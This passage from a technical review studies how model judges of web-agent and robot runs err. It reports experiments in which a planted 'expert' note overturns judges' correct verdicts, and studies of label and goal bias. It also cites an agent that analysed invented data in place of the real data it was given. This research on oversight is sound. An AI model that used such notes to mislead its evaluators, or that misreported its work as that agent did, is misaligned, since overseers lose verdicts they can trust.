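Rosset and colleagues come closest to repeating these measurements with a newer model, and they use human labels instead of scripts. They tested two existing judges, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, on 140 runs labeled by in-house experts and 106 labeled by outside annotators. They then replaced each judge's model with GPT-5.2 and kept the prompts and screenshot selection the same.

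With GPT-4o, the WebVoyager judge approved 45% of the failures in the in-house set. With GPT-5.2, it approved 10%, but the share of real successes it rejected rose from 24% to 44%. In the other set, the share of failures it approved fell from 60% to 28%. WebJudge changed in the same direction.

The Universal Verifier, also running on GPT-5.2, approved 1% of the failures in the in-house set and 8% in the other, while rejecting about a third of the successes in each. Rosset and colleagues credit its design, which checks each criterion against the screenshots most relevant to it. The design combines many changes, so the result doesn't show how much writing the criteria before seeing the run contributed.

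People can be lenient too. The outside annotators first judged each run from the instruction, the criteria and the recording, and then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons. They changed 34 of their outcome verdicts, about one in six, including 31 from success to failure. Some may have been deferring to the verifier. But one annotator said that, on rechecking the screenshots, they realized they had been "filling in gaps with 'likely true' background knowledge" about which services a parcel shop offers. General knowledge, rather than the instruction, had distorted their reading of the evidence.

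*Fara-7B* (2025), the report on an earlier model in the same series as Fara-1.5, gives error rates for a training-data filter that combined three language-model judges. The filter approved 16.7% of the runs that humans labeled as failures and rejected 18.4% of those they labeled as successes.

### Judges of robot videos

Judges that decide whether a robot succeeded also usually see the instruction. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Guessing scores 0.50, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77.

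Scores depended heavily on what the judge had to see. When an object's movement was enough to show whether a run had succeeded, the best models scored close to perfect, up to 0.95 on one source. In assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully seated, no model scored above 0.60.

Navasardyan and colleagues also read the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-it, the best open model in the comparison. In uncertain cases, it tended to conclude that the robot had succeeded. Its reasoning about one failed stacking attempt included the question of whether there was any reason to believe the attempt had failed, followed by the answer "No". In another recording, the robot dropped an apple it was supposed to put in a bowl. The bowl stayed empty, but the model's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside it. The researchers read only a small share of the errors and followed no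 fixed protocol, so these cases show that the problem occurs but not how often.

More computation barely improved these judges' accuracy. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone. Gemma's reasoning was also longer when its answers were wrong than when they were right, so its mistakes were not due to overly short reasoning.

Some robot judges instead reject successful runs. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to detect robot failures, labeled all 30 failures in one source as failures, but also 28 of the 30 successes. Its developers had reported 80.6% accuracy on a test set in which about 80% of the runs were failures, so a judge that always answers "failure" would do about as well.

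*Guardian* (2025) reports a more balanced detector, which recognized 91% of successful attempts and 76% of failed ones, so it passed about a quarter of the failures. (The paper counts a detected failure as a "positive", so its 9% "false-positive rate" is the share of successes that the detector rejected.) When Navasardyan and colleagues tested Guardian, it scored 0.85 and 0.74 on two sources from its own developers, but averaged 0.63 over all the sources they scored.

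A similar drop appears in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), which fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model on 52,598 records of robot attempts. On new recordings of a familiar robot, the resulting judge had a balanced accuracy of 95.2%. For unfamiliar laboratories and robots, Chen reports a different measure, the probability that the judge ranks a random success above a random failure. The judge scored 0.89, slightly below the 0.90 the model scored before fine-tuning.

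The following table lists the error rates of informed judges from sources that give both rates. Differences between rows also reflect the tasks and agents, so the table is not a ranking of the judges.

| Judge | Runs | Failures approved | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, step by step (Andrade and colleagues) | VisualWebArena | 53% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, step by step (Andrade and colleagues) | OSWorld | 37% | 3% |
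| GPT-5, extended reasoning (Andrade and colleagues) | VisualWebArena | 29% | 17% |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning (Andrade and colleagues) | OSWorld | 14% | 10% |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 (Rosset and colleagues) | Web, in-house labels | 10% | 44% |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 (Rosset and colleagues) | Web, outside labels | 28% | 18% |
| Universal Verifier (Rosset and colleagues) | Web, in-house labels | 1% | 32% |
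| Universal Verifier (Rosset and colleagues) | Web, outside labels | 8% | 31% |
| Three combined judges (*Fara-7B*) | Web | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| Guardian (*Guardian*) | Robot attempts | 24% | 9% |

### Whether false approvals are evidence of anchoring

Instruction anchoring could produce such errors, but these studies can't show that it did, because they don't compare the same judge on the same runs with and without the instruction. A judge can't assess success without the instruction, so the comparison has to use a different question, such as what the agent did or was trying to do.

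The runs are also poorly suited to testing whether judges misread an agent's goal. In most of the failed web runs, the agent was probably trying to do the assigned task, so a judge that assumes so will be right about the goal, even if it is wrong about the outcome. The test requires runs in which the agent was pursuing something else.

Errors in the scripts behind Andrade and colleagues' figures can explain only a small part of the false approvals. The repaired scripts still rejected 8% of the runs that people considered successes. At that rate, about four in every 100 runs in the main set would be successes recorded as failures, or roughly 8% of all recorded failures. The step-by-step judge approved 53% of the recorded failures. The human labels may have been too generous, though. An expert on Rosset and colleagues' team re-examined 30 supposedly successful runs from the benchmark that supplied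 the labels and found that 8 were failures by the team's own standard. Scripts that are too generous hide false approvals. In one web task, the agent named a location without opening the item's page, and the judge claimed that the location appeared on that page. The answer happened to match the script, so the approval counted as correct.

Weak perception probably explains more. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged three agents on the same VisualWebArena tasks, it rejected 63% of the two weaker agents' failures but only 47% of the strongest agent's. The instructions were the same, so the difference must come from the runs, and a strong agent's failures are presumably harder to spot. In another test, Navasardyan and colleagues cropped the robot videos to the region that would settle the outcome and left the instruction unchanged. Gemini 3 Flash's average score rose from 0.773 to 0.797, and its score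 on one set of simulated runs rose from 0.69 to 0.80. Better images helped, but most of the errors remained.

Judges don't seem to do worst when the robot does something other than what it was told, as they should if the instruction strongly controlled what they saw. Guardian caught 85% of the attempts in which the robot handled the wrong object, better than its average for failures. In the errors they read, Navasardyan and colleagues likewise found that models mostly noticed a wrong object or color and mostly missed slipped grasps and misplaced objects. These results count against a strong effect on verdicts, but a judge that notices the wrong object can still assume that the robot was trying to pick up the right one.

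The best evidence for anchoring comes from descriptions such as the "cheapest" deodorant and the apple in the bowl, where the judge reported what the instruction called for although the recording did not show it. But a judge biased toward approval might produce the same false details to justify its verdict. The swap test described earlier could separate these explanations if the tester asked where the apple ended up instead of asking for a verdict. A judge that was only justifying an approval should then report that the apple fell, whatever the instruction.

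## Experiments that change only what the judge is told

An experimenter can test whether a piece of context biases a judge by giving the same model the same recording and question twice and changing only that context. Any difference beyond the judge's ordinary variation then comes from the context. The studies of approval rates did not make this comparison. Several other experiments did, but they varied a reviewer's verdict, a label or the stated purpose of the answer. None varied the agent's instruction, so their results apply to instruction anchoring only by analogy.

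A difference between the judge's two answers is an error only if the context should not have affected them. Most of these experiments therefore use context that is false or irrelevant. An instruction is usually neither, so this method is harder to apply to instructions.

### A false note from an expert

Brown and colleagues tested four judges that have tools: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge received the agent's full trajectory and instructions to investigate before answering, and it could run code, query the database or open the files the agent had left behind. Such a judge ought to be hard to mislead because it can check everything itself. The trajectories came from three parts of AJ-Bench (database tasks, file tasks and web research), from SWE-Bench-Verified, where agents fix software bugs, and from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where they work at a command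 line. Each dataset's own checks determined the correct verdicts.

Each judge first evaluated each run three times, and the majority verdict counted. It then evaluated the run three more times with one sentence added to its prompt. The sentence claimed that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and "determined with confidence that the agent left some of the task's requirements UNMET", or that the agent had met all of them, whichever contradicted the judge's first majority verdict. The main measure, the harmful flip rate, is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong when the sentence was added.

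| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned, average of five datasets | Lowest and highest dataset | Accuracy without a note | Accuracy if every note misleads | Accuracy with notes in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 40% | 36%, 48% | 76% | 47% | 62% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 12%, 77% | 72% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 6%, 48% | 71% | 51% | 63% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 3%, 27% | 75% | 67% | 75% |

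The paper's headline figure of "up to 40%" is the average for Opus 4.7. The highest single figure is 77%, for Qwen3-235B on the database tasks, where it reversed 36 of its 47 correct verdicts. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without notes and the least accurate when every note was misleading. The last column also counts the wrong verdicts that a note corrected. By that measure, the notes did Sonnet 4.6 no net harm, because they corrected about as many of its verdicts as they made wrong.

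Some verdicts would have changed without any note, since a majority of three votes can come out differently when the vote is repeated. A second set of three votes without the note would have shown how many. A much weaker note gives an upper limit. It read "I only skimmed this quickly" and added that the agent might not have finished, or the reverse. It overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, while the expert's note overturned 31%. Even if all the changes under the weak note were random, about 20 percentage points would still be due to the expert's note.

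Brown and colleagues suspect that judges resist anchoring better when they can settle a verdict by running a test, as on SWE-Bench-Verified. Sonnet 4.6's result fits this explanation, since it reversed only 3% of its correct verdicts there. But Opus 4.7 reversed 37% and GPT-OSS-120B 36%, so being able to run tests did not protect every judge.

Notes claiming failure usually overturned a larger share of the correct verdicts they contradicted than notes claiming success did. The rates were 61% and 34% on database tasks, 50% and 18% on file tasks, 53% and 14% on web research, and 28% and 5% on Terminal-Bench. Only SWE-Bench-Verified showed the opposite pattern, at 21% and 36%. The overall result is the reverse of agreement bias, but the two findings may be compatible. When a lenient judge rejects a run, the failure is probably obvious, so the verdict is hard to overturn. Its correct approvals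 include more doubtful cases.

### What the note has to claim

In a separate test, Brown and colleagues varied the wording. They showed Sonnet 4.6 failed runs along with a list of seven or nine kinds of error, and it marked the ones it found. A note then named all the errors on the list. They measured the effect as the share of previously unmarked errors that the judge marked after the note, so 100% would mean that it accepted everything in the note.

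A note stating that an expert had found these errors had an effect of 65%, while a command to treat the run as having them had an effect of 46%. Notes that reported a flag and asked the judge to verify it, or simply told the judge to check, had effects of 22% to 24%. The effect also varied with the claimed source. In otherwise similar notes, it was 80% for a domain expert, 62% when no source was named and 38% for an earlier language-model judge. When the source was an automated checker, the effect was 62% with the word "definitely" and 22% with "possibly". The same note had an effect of 77% in the system prompt, which holds the judge's standing instructions, and 43% in a single message within the trajectory.

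These results suggest that an instruction to an agent should influence a verdict much less than an expert's note does, because an instruction doesn't assert that anything happened. But it does direct the judge's attention to one possibility, as the requests to check did, and those still had some effect. It also usually appears in the part of the prompt where notes worked best. The experiments measured effects on which errors a judge reports, so they provide little evidence about how it decides what the agent was trying to do, which it can't look up in a database.

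### How the judges came to agree with the note

Brown and colleagues had three models (Opus 4.7, which was also one of the judges under test, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4-Maverick) compare each overturned evaluation with the same judge's evaluation without the note, and sort the reversals into three groups:

- In *over-trust*, the judge finds the same evidence, reaches the right conclusion and then gives the verdict in the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 customer records into a database correctly. It then wrote that it would "defer to the expert's judgment" and failed the run.
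- In *hallucination*, the judge invents a fact or a requirement. One judge confirmed that all nine files were in the right folders, then decided that the agent had worked in a backup directory that would not count.
- In *under-investigation*, the judge stops looking too early. One agent had to analyze a company's 300,000 employees and instead analyzed 12 that it had made up. Without the note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables, found the discrepancy and scored the run 25 out of 100. With a note claiming success, it stopped at the invented table and gave the run 95.

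Over-trust accounted for 67% of the harmful reversals by Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by Opus. (It is unclear which version of Opus the 75% refers to, because all the results tables name Opus 4.7 but two passages about this analysis say Opus 4.6.) The other two judges' errors were spread more evenly across the three groups. In a check of 97 of the reversals, three people classed 73% as over-trust, 18% as under-investigation and 9% as hallucination. The models had classed 26 of the 97 as hallucination, compared with the people's nine, so the models overstated how often judges invent things.

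The three groups correspond to different errors in the Bayesian calculation. A judge that over-trusts describes the evidence correctly but gives the note too much weight, which is much like overweighting its prior. A judge that hallucinates distorts the likelihood. A judge that under-investigates changes which evidence enters the calculation. This last error is possible when the judge chooses which screenshots to enlarge, but not when it reads a complete recording once.

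Over-trust also includes the subtler distortion described earlier, in which a judge reports the same facts but interprets them differently. In one web research task, an agent had to identify museum instruments and called an erhu, a Chinese fiddle, a "huqin". In both evaluations the judge established that the erhu belongs to the huqin family, but it accepted the name as close enough without the note and considered it wrong with the note. Comparing the reported facts would not have revealed this. The models attributed a larger share of the reversals to over-trust on questions with no firm external standard, such as how robust a piece of software is, than on questions of plain success or failure. Questions about the agent's intentions probably also lack a firm external standard.

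Longer investigations went with more reversals for the two Claude judges (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23) and fewer for the other two. This doesn't show that investigating makes a judge more deferential, because unclear runs may both take longer to investigate and leave more room for doubt.

### When a judge should defer

The researchers knew that the note was uninformative, but they didn't tell the judge this or how reliable such notes are. A confident verdict from an expert is normally good evidence, and a judge that ignored it would often be wrong. How much the judge should defer to such notes depends on how reliable they are.

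The customer records show how strong the note would have to be to justify the judge's change of verdict. Without the note, the judge gave a probability of 0.99 that the run had succeeded, or odds of 99 to 1. With it, the judge failed the run with a confidence of 0.7, or odds of 3 to 7 for success. That change requires evidence of 231 to 1 against success. If the judge's 0.99 was justified and the expert's errors were independent of its own, the expert would have to be right in about 99.6% of cases.

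However, the 0.99 was probably not justified as a general rule. Without notes, the four judges got between 55% and 74% of the database tasks right. A judge that is right about 75% of the time should defer to an expert who is right 90% of the time, unless it has a special reason for confidence in the case at hand. Here the judge had such a reason because it had counted the rows, and the mistake was to treat that direct check as no better than a general impression.

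Brown and colleagues added one line to Sonnet 4.6's prompt saying that any earlier review might be unreliable and that the judge should reach its own conclusion. With this warning, the note overturned 5% of correct verdicts, down from 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts, down from 30%. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for every criterion had a smaller effect, with the note overturning 16% of correct verdicts and correcting 19% of wrong ones.

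Some of the lost corrections were not worth having. In about a third of the corrections across the four judges, the note had prompted a check that the judge had skipped before. In one case, a web page was blocked. Without the note, the judge assumed the agent's claim about the page was true. With the note, it found an archived copy and saw that the claim was false. In another 29%, the judge merely copied a verdict that happened to be right.

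The equivalent warning for instruction anchoring would be that the agent may not have pursued its instruction. It could have the same side effect, because the instruction matches the agent's actual goal far more often than these notes matched the correct verdict. The experiment can't measure how large that effect would be, because every judge saw the task in both conditions.

### Labels on summaries

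*Faithful or Fabricated?* describes a similar experiment on judges that compare two summaries of a document and explain their choice. The judges were five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the tests, the same language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was really better. Two people compared 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

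The experiment had five conditions. In the first four, the judge received no labels (*blind*), labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to an older extraction program (*true*), the same labels swapped (*flip*), or an official-looking but meaningless badge (*placebo*). In the fifth, *reveal-after*, it judged with the swapped labels and then received the original ones. One model had written both paraphrases, so even the "true" labels were inaccurate.

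To measure the effect on verdicts, the researchers compare each condition with the blind one. If P(f) is the probability of choosing the summary that the label favors, the shift toward the label is

shift = max(0, P(f | label) − P(f | blind))

They define shifts toward the other summary and toward a tie in the same way, then divide the shift that follows the label by the sum of all three. The ratio is 1 if all the movement follows the label and 0 if none does. It doesn't measure the size of the movement, so a judge that changes two verdicts in a thousand can also score 1.

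The following table gives the share of 1,000 comparisons in which a judge that answered directly chose the first summary.

| Judge | No labels | "True" labels | Exchanged labels | Meaningless badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

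Adding labels changed the verdicts greatly, but exchanging them hardly did. A judge that preferred whichever summary carried the language-model label should have switched to the second summary in the third column. The paper calls the anchoring under exchanged labels "negligible" in one place and "strong" in another. The presence of labels seems to have made these judges favor one side, more or less regardless of which summary carried which label. Comparing labels only with no labels would have missed this. In a test of instruction anchoring, a difference between the informed and the blind judge could likewise come from the longer prompt, so the tester also needs to exchange one instruction for another.

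Judges that answered directly changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts when they learned the original labels after a first verdict. That is surprising if the two sets of labels led to nearly the same choices in separate runs. The judges may have been reacting to being corrected, regardless of the correction's content.

The researchers also compared explanations, using only cases where the verdict stayed the same. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the distance between two embeddings as (1 − cosine)/2. The average distance from the blind explanation was 0.75 to 0.81, which is hard to accept because 0.5 already means that two embeddings have nothing in common. A second score gives the share of explanations closer in meaning to the favored label than to the other one. It reached about 0.43 for Mistral-7B but was at most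 0.10 for three of the judges. This score can't show that the labels caused the resemblance without the same score for the blind explanations. The method is still useful for studying instruction anchoring, because a judge's account of the behavior could change while its verdict stays the same.

The proposed remedy, *Proof-Before-Preference*, has three steps. The judge first writes final notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with a quotation for each point and no verdict. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone, and finally adds up the scores. Judges using this method called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties under every labeling, and their remaining choices were evenly divided. The judges changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts after the labels were corrected. Asking for the same four criteria without fixing the notes first did not help, and for most judges the labels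 changed the verdicts at least as much as when they answered directly.

A judge that nearly always declares a tie will pass any test of this kind. Here a tie was nearly always correct, so these pairs can't show whether the judge would still detect a real difference. The labels also stayed visible while the judge wrote its notes, so they could have influenced the notes. For a judge of trajectories, the corresponding step would be to record what the gripper did before deciding what task the robot was attempting, and an instruction visible at that point could distort the record.

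### Telling a model what its answer is for

A stated purpose is closer to an instruction than a label is, because it conveys what someone wants. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini transcripts of large American companies' earnings calls and asked it to rate each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1. A second version of the prompt added only a sentence explaining that the score would later help predict the company's monthly stock return.

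Sentiment has no correct value to compare the scores with, so the researchers measured how well the scores predicted returns. Each month they calculated the profit from buying the fifth of companies with the highest scores and selling the fifth with the lowest. The model's training data ended on October 1, 2023, in the middle of the study period. Before that date, trading on the goal-aware prompt's scores earned 1.55% a month, and trading on the goal-blind prompt's scores earned 1.07%. After it, the figures were 2.27% and 2.24%.

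If the extra sentence had made the model read the transcripts more carefully, the advantage should have continued after the cutoff. Cao and colleagues conclude that the sentence led the model to draw on what it had learned in training about how these companies later performed. They found the same pattern when they used the model's competition ratings to predict earnings. The period after the cutoff covers only 15 months, but a regression test also rejected the hypothesis that the extra sentence had the same effect before and after the cutoff.

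In another test, implying the purpose had nearly the same effect as stating it. The researchers used the goal-blind prompt but put before it a short exchange in which a user asked whether sentiment scores predict stock returns. Telling the model to disregard later outcomes weakened the effect without removing it. A judge may similarly infer an instruction it is never shown if traces of that instruction remain in what it reads.

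The study suggests a possible source of the false details in a judge's account. A model told the purpose of a rating fills in what it remembers about the company. Similarly, a judge told that an apple was supposed to end up in a bowl may fill in how such recordings usually end. But the sentence about stock returns described what the researchers wanted from the model's own answer and contained no information about the company, whereas an agent's instruction is about somebody else's behavior and is real evidence about the goal.

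### Choosing what to test

The studies so far concern how models interpret evidence. Confirmation bias can also affect the search for evidence, as in Wason's experiment with number triples. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with language models, using starting triples that fitted four different rules. In each game the model guessed the rule, proposed a new triple, learned whether the triple obeyed the rule, and guessed again, for up to 45 turns.

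Suppose the model guesses "even numbers" and the hidden rule is "increasing numbers". The triple 4, 6, 8 fits both, so testing it will never expose the mistake. Testing 1, 3, 5 will, because the answer is yes even though the numbers are odd. The researchers measure bias as the number of tests that contradict the model's current guess divided by the number that agree with it. With the standard prompt, this ratio was below 1 in all 11 model settings (some models appear twice, with reasoning on and off). Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, and models that tested more triples that contradicted their guesses tended to find the rule more often.

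Jhaveri and colleagues report that two prompts borrowed from research on people raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. The first is an instruction to pick a feature of the last triple and try the opposite. The second is an instruction to find two rules, the hidden one and its complement, so that a triple that breaks the hidden rule also counts as a discovery. The 42% and 56% averages match the six settings with reasoning in their results table. In the five settings without reasoning, the average rose from 19% to 25% with the first prompt and fell to 13% with the second.

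Reasoning also improved success without reducing the bias, so a model can evidently make good use of poorly chosen evidence. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B found the rule in 41% of games, up from 33%, although its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

A judge with a fixed recording can't run a new test on the robot, so this bias matters mainly for judges with tools. It also favors the model's own guess, whereas an instruction comes from outside the model. But the judge that stopped at the 12 invented employees made a similar mistake, and a judge that expects an attempt at the bowl might enlarge only the frames near the bowl. Following the prompts, we could ask it to look for what the recording should show if the arm was heading for the rack.

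### The missing experiment

A tester can easily swap instructions in robot recordings by pairing one video with the instruction from another. Suppose a reward model, a judge that scores robot behavior for training, is given a video of the arm putting the tape in the bowl and an instruction about the green container. It should give a low score. If it gives a high one, it either didn't use the instruction or misinterpreted the video. This is a useful check of whether the model uses both inputs, but a change in score isn't a sign of anchoring, because the score is supposed to change with the instruction. A test of anchoring needs an answer that should stay the same, such as what the gripper did, or one that should change by a known amount.

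In their experiment on communicating agents, Ying and colleagues compared goal inference with and without a request on the same runs. However, the observers were people, and every request fitted the actions. The literature still lacks a version of this comparison that uses model judges and adds a third condition in which the instruction is plausible but wrong.

The recordings have to come from an agent whose goal is known independently of any instruction. A scripted robot arm in a simulator would work, with half of the runs programmed to take the container to the bowl and half to take it to the rack. The tester cuts each recording at several points, some before the two paths separate and some after. The behavior fits both goals equally well until the paths separate, and later cuts favor one goal by an amount the tester can calculate from the script. Scripted runs contain no written reasoning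 that could reveal the goal, and they rule out self-preference because no language model produced them.

Each judge then sees every recording in three fresh conversations, one with the true instruction, one with no instruction, and one with the wrong instruction. As controls, repeating each condition measures ordinary variation, and giving the judge an irrelevant text of the same length as the instruction measures the effect of a longer prompt. The judge describes the movement, gives a probability for each goal, and says in a separate conversation whether the run succeeded. The separation prevents the judge from fitting its description to its verdict.

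The judge also needs to know how far to trust the instruction. Suppose the prompt says that the instruction names the arm's real goal in a proportion q of runs and the other goal in the rest. Let λ be the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for bowl against rack. With the two goals equally common, the correct log odds for the bowl are

bowl instruction: λ + log(q / (1 − q))

no instruction: λ

rack instruction: λ − log(q / (1 − q))

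Subtracting the third line from the first gives 2 log(q / (1 − q)). The evidence in the recording cancels, so the tester knows how far the judge's answer should move without knowing how a good judge would read the video. If q is 0.8 and the recording favors neither goal, the probability of the bowl should rise from 0.2 with the rack instruction to 0.8 with the bowl instruction, a change of 2.8 in log odds. A judge that squared the prior odds would go from 0.06 to 0.94, a change of 5.5. Anchoring is the part of the change above 2.8 that ordinary variation doesn't explain.

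If the excess is about the same on clear and unclear recordings and the descriptions don't change, the judge is probably giving the instruction too much weight. If the descriptions change, or the excess grows as the recording becomes less clear, the instruction is probably distorting how the judge reads the video. A movement of about 2.8 with stable descriptions would be evidence against anchoring for that judge and that kind of task. The tester should also run a version that omits any information about q, since judges in use rarely have it. The correct movement is then unknown, but it would still be an error if the judge's description of what the gripper did changed.

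Several hundred recordings would be enough for a first answer. If switching instructions changes whether the judge chooses the right goal on 20% of 400 independent recordings, the difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Several cuts of one run are not independent, so they don't count as separate recordings.

Accuracy alone would not reveal anchoring, because a judge that trusts a usually reliable instruction will rightly be misled by the occasional wrong one. It would show when the instruction is worth having. Let a be the judge's accuracy with the true instruction, b its accuracy with the wrong one, and c its accuracy with none. If a is larger than b, showing the instruction improves accuracy overall when

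q > (c − b) / (a − b)

With invented accuracies of 90%, 40% and 70%, the threshold is 60%. If a developer's agents pursued their instructions in more than 60% of runs, the judge would identify more goals correctly when shown the instruction, even if it was anchored.

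## Reconstructing the instruction from the behavior

In blind goal inference, a judge infers the agent's goal from the recording without seeing the instruction, so it can't read the instruction into the agent's behavior. A close match between the inferred goal and the instruction suggests that the agent pursued the task it was given. Researchers have used this procedure mainly to train agents and to choose among their answers. The hardest part is keeping the instruction hidden from the judge, because trajectories tend to repeat it.

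### The procedure

With i for the instruction and τ for the trajectory, as before, the procedure has four steps:

1. Remove the instruction from τ, along with anything that gives it away. Call what remains ψ(τ).
2. Show ψ(τ) to a model, the *reconstructor*, and ask what task the agent was working on. Call its answer ĝ.
3. Compare ĝ with i and express the match as a number.
4. Use the number as a reward, as a cutoff for accepting runs, or to pick the best of several runs.

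For the container run, the reconstructor might output "move the green container next to the bowl". The original instruction was to put the container in the bowl, so the match would be only partial, which seems right for an ambiguous run.

A single answer doesn't show how uncertain the reconstructor is. In the worked example with even priors, the bowl had a probability of 0.25. A reconstructor that always returns the most likely goal would return "rack" every time, and the run would score as a complete mismatch. If it instead samples goals in proportion to their probability, it will return the bowl about a quarter of the time, so averaging the match over 20 samples would give roughly 0.25.

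*CCQA* (2025) applies the procedure to answers from small language models. When no answer has a clear majority across several attempts at a question, the method regenerates a question from each solution and keeps the solution whose question is most similar to the original.

The idea comes from back-translation, in which researchers create training pairs for a translation model by machine-translating text from the target language into the source language. *Cycle consistency* extends this by training two models together so that translating a sentence into the other language and back recovers the original, as Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *CYCLE-INSTRUCT*.

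### Measuring the match

The comparison that needs the least compute converts the instruction and the inferred goal into embeddings and measures how close they are. It works well for catching gross mismatches. Shen and colleagues generate question-and-answer pairs to train language models, and use embedding distance to discard the 5% that their models reconstruct worst. The filter raised the trained model's average benchmark score from 53.2 to 54.2 on one dataset and left it at about 51 on another.

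Embeddings are less reliable when a single word changes the task. "Buy the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" and "buy the latest train ticket to Edinburgh" are different tasks, but their embeddings will probably be closer than those of two differently worded descriptions of the same purchase.

A language model can instead judge whether the two texts describe the same task. It should distinguish "earliest" from "latest", but it may be too lenient with vague descriptions. For example, if the reconstructor answers "do something with the green container", the model may accept that as equivalent to putting the container in the bowl. Because the comparing model sees the original instruction, it could read that instruction into the vague answer. It can't misread the recording, because it never sees it. One safeguard is to ask separately whether satisfying the first goal would satisfy the second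 and whether the reverse holds. Berkovitch and colleagues draw this distinction.

The last option skips the generated answer and asks how probable the actual instruction is given the trajectory. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation*, used this likelihood as a reward for agents that follow written directions through 3D models of real buildings. They first trained a small language model, which they call the critic, to predict the directions from routes that people had demonstrated. They then froze it and rewarded the agent according to

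R = P(i | τ), normalized by the length of the instruction

Adding this reward to one based on the distance to the target raised the success rate in unfamiliar buildings from 40.6% to 42.5%, but made almost no difference in familiar ones. In another experiment, the agent practiced in the test buildings without any information about the targets, and learned from those of its own runs that the critic scored highest. Its success rate rose from 43% to 60.5%. The practice gave it an advantage over agents new to those buildings, but the critic's scores alone determined which runs it imitated.

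The paper also shows how this measure fails. One agent had to go down some stairs, turn left, continue to the laundry room and wait there. It followed most of the directions but stopped 5.5 meters from the target, and the critic gave the run 0.54. Another run, which ended exactly where it was supposed to, scored 0.53. The two runs had different instructions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the critic evidently gave little weight to the first agent's failure to reach the laundry room.

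Directions in this dataset average 29 words. Suppose the critic gives each word in a 29-word direction a probability of 0.9 when the run fits, and the score is the geometric mean of these probabilities. If the run contradicts one decisive word and that word's probability falls to 0.05, the score drops only from 0.90 to 0.81.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains a model to reconstruct a text from another model's internal activations, also points out that word-by-word likelihood weights every word equally. It adds rewards for reconstructions that retain key words and contain enough information to answer questions about the original's gist and details. For the navigation task, one detail question would be which room the agent had to reach.

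Likelihood also favors common instructions, which are fairly probable whatever the trajectory contains. Subtracting the log probability of the instruction without any trajectory removes this advantage:

log P(i | τ) − log P(i) = log P(τ | i) − log P(τ)

The right side is the log likelihood ratio for this instruction against the average over all instructions. Comparing only runs that share an instruction has the same effect, because they all have the same log P(i).

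### Cycle-Consistent Search

*Cycle-Consistent Search* (An, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses blind reconstruction to train language-model agents that answer questions by querying a search engine and reading the results. Developers normally train such agents by rewarding correct answers, which are expensive to collect. An and colleagues instead reward a run when another model can recover the question from it. They hypothesize that a good search preserves all the requirements in the question.

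In one of their examples, the agent must find the population of the city where the architect of the Burj Khalifa was born. In a good run, it identifies Adrian Smith, finds that he was born in Chicago and looks up Chicago's population. If the agent stops at the birthplace, nothing in the run shows that the question was about population. In a third run, the agent looks up the tower's chief structural engineer instead and ends with the population of Fulton, Missouri. An informed judge might overlook this substitution because the instruction primes it for a search about the architect. A blind reconstructor should produce a question about the engineer, although the two questions may still have similar embeddings.

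The method's objective is the mutual information between the question Q and the trajectory T:

I(Q; T) = H(Q) − H(Q | T)

H(Q) is the *entropy* of the questions, which measures an observer's uncertainty before seeing the run. H(Q | T) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. With 1,024 equally likely questions, H(Q) is 10 bits. If a run narrows them to four equally likely ones, 2 bits remain, so the run carries 8 bits of information about the question.

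Training the agent doesn't change H(Q), so maximizing the mutual information means maximizing the average of log P(q | τ), where q is the question the agent received. The exact probability is too hard to compute. An and colleagues therefore use a frozen reconstructor, a model that stays the same throughout training, and give it only the filtered trajectory:

maximize E[ log P_φ(q | ψ(τ)) ]

Here E is the average over questions and runs, and φ stands for the reconstructor's fixed parameters. Filtering can only remove information, and an imperfect reconstructor can only do worse on average than the exact probability. It follows that

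I(Q; T) ≥ H(Q) + E[ log P_φ(q | ψ(τ)) ]

A high value on the right guarantees that the runs contain the information, but the agent may not have found it by searching. For example, an agent that copies the question into its first query conveys all 10 bits before any results arrive.

The actual reward is simpler. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes one reconstructed question q̂ for each run, an embedding model converts both questions into embeddings, E(q) and E(q̂), and the reward is the cosine similarity between them:

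r = cos(E(q), E(q̂))

The inequality concerns probabilities, so it doesn't carry over to this reward.

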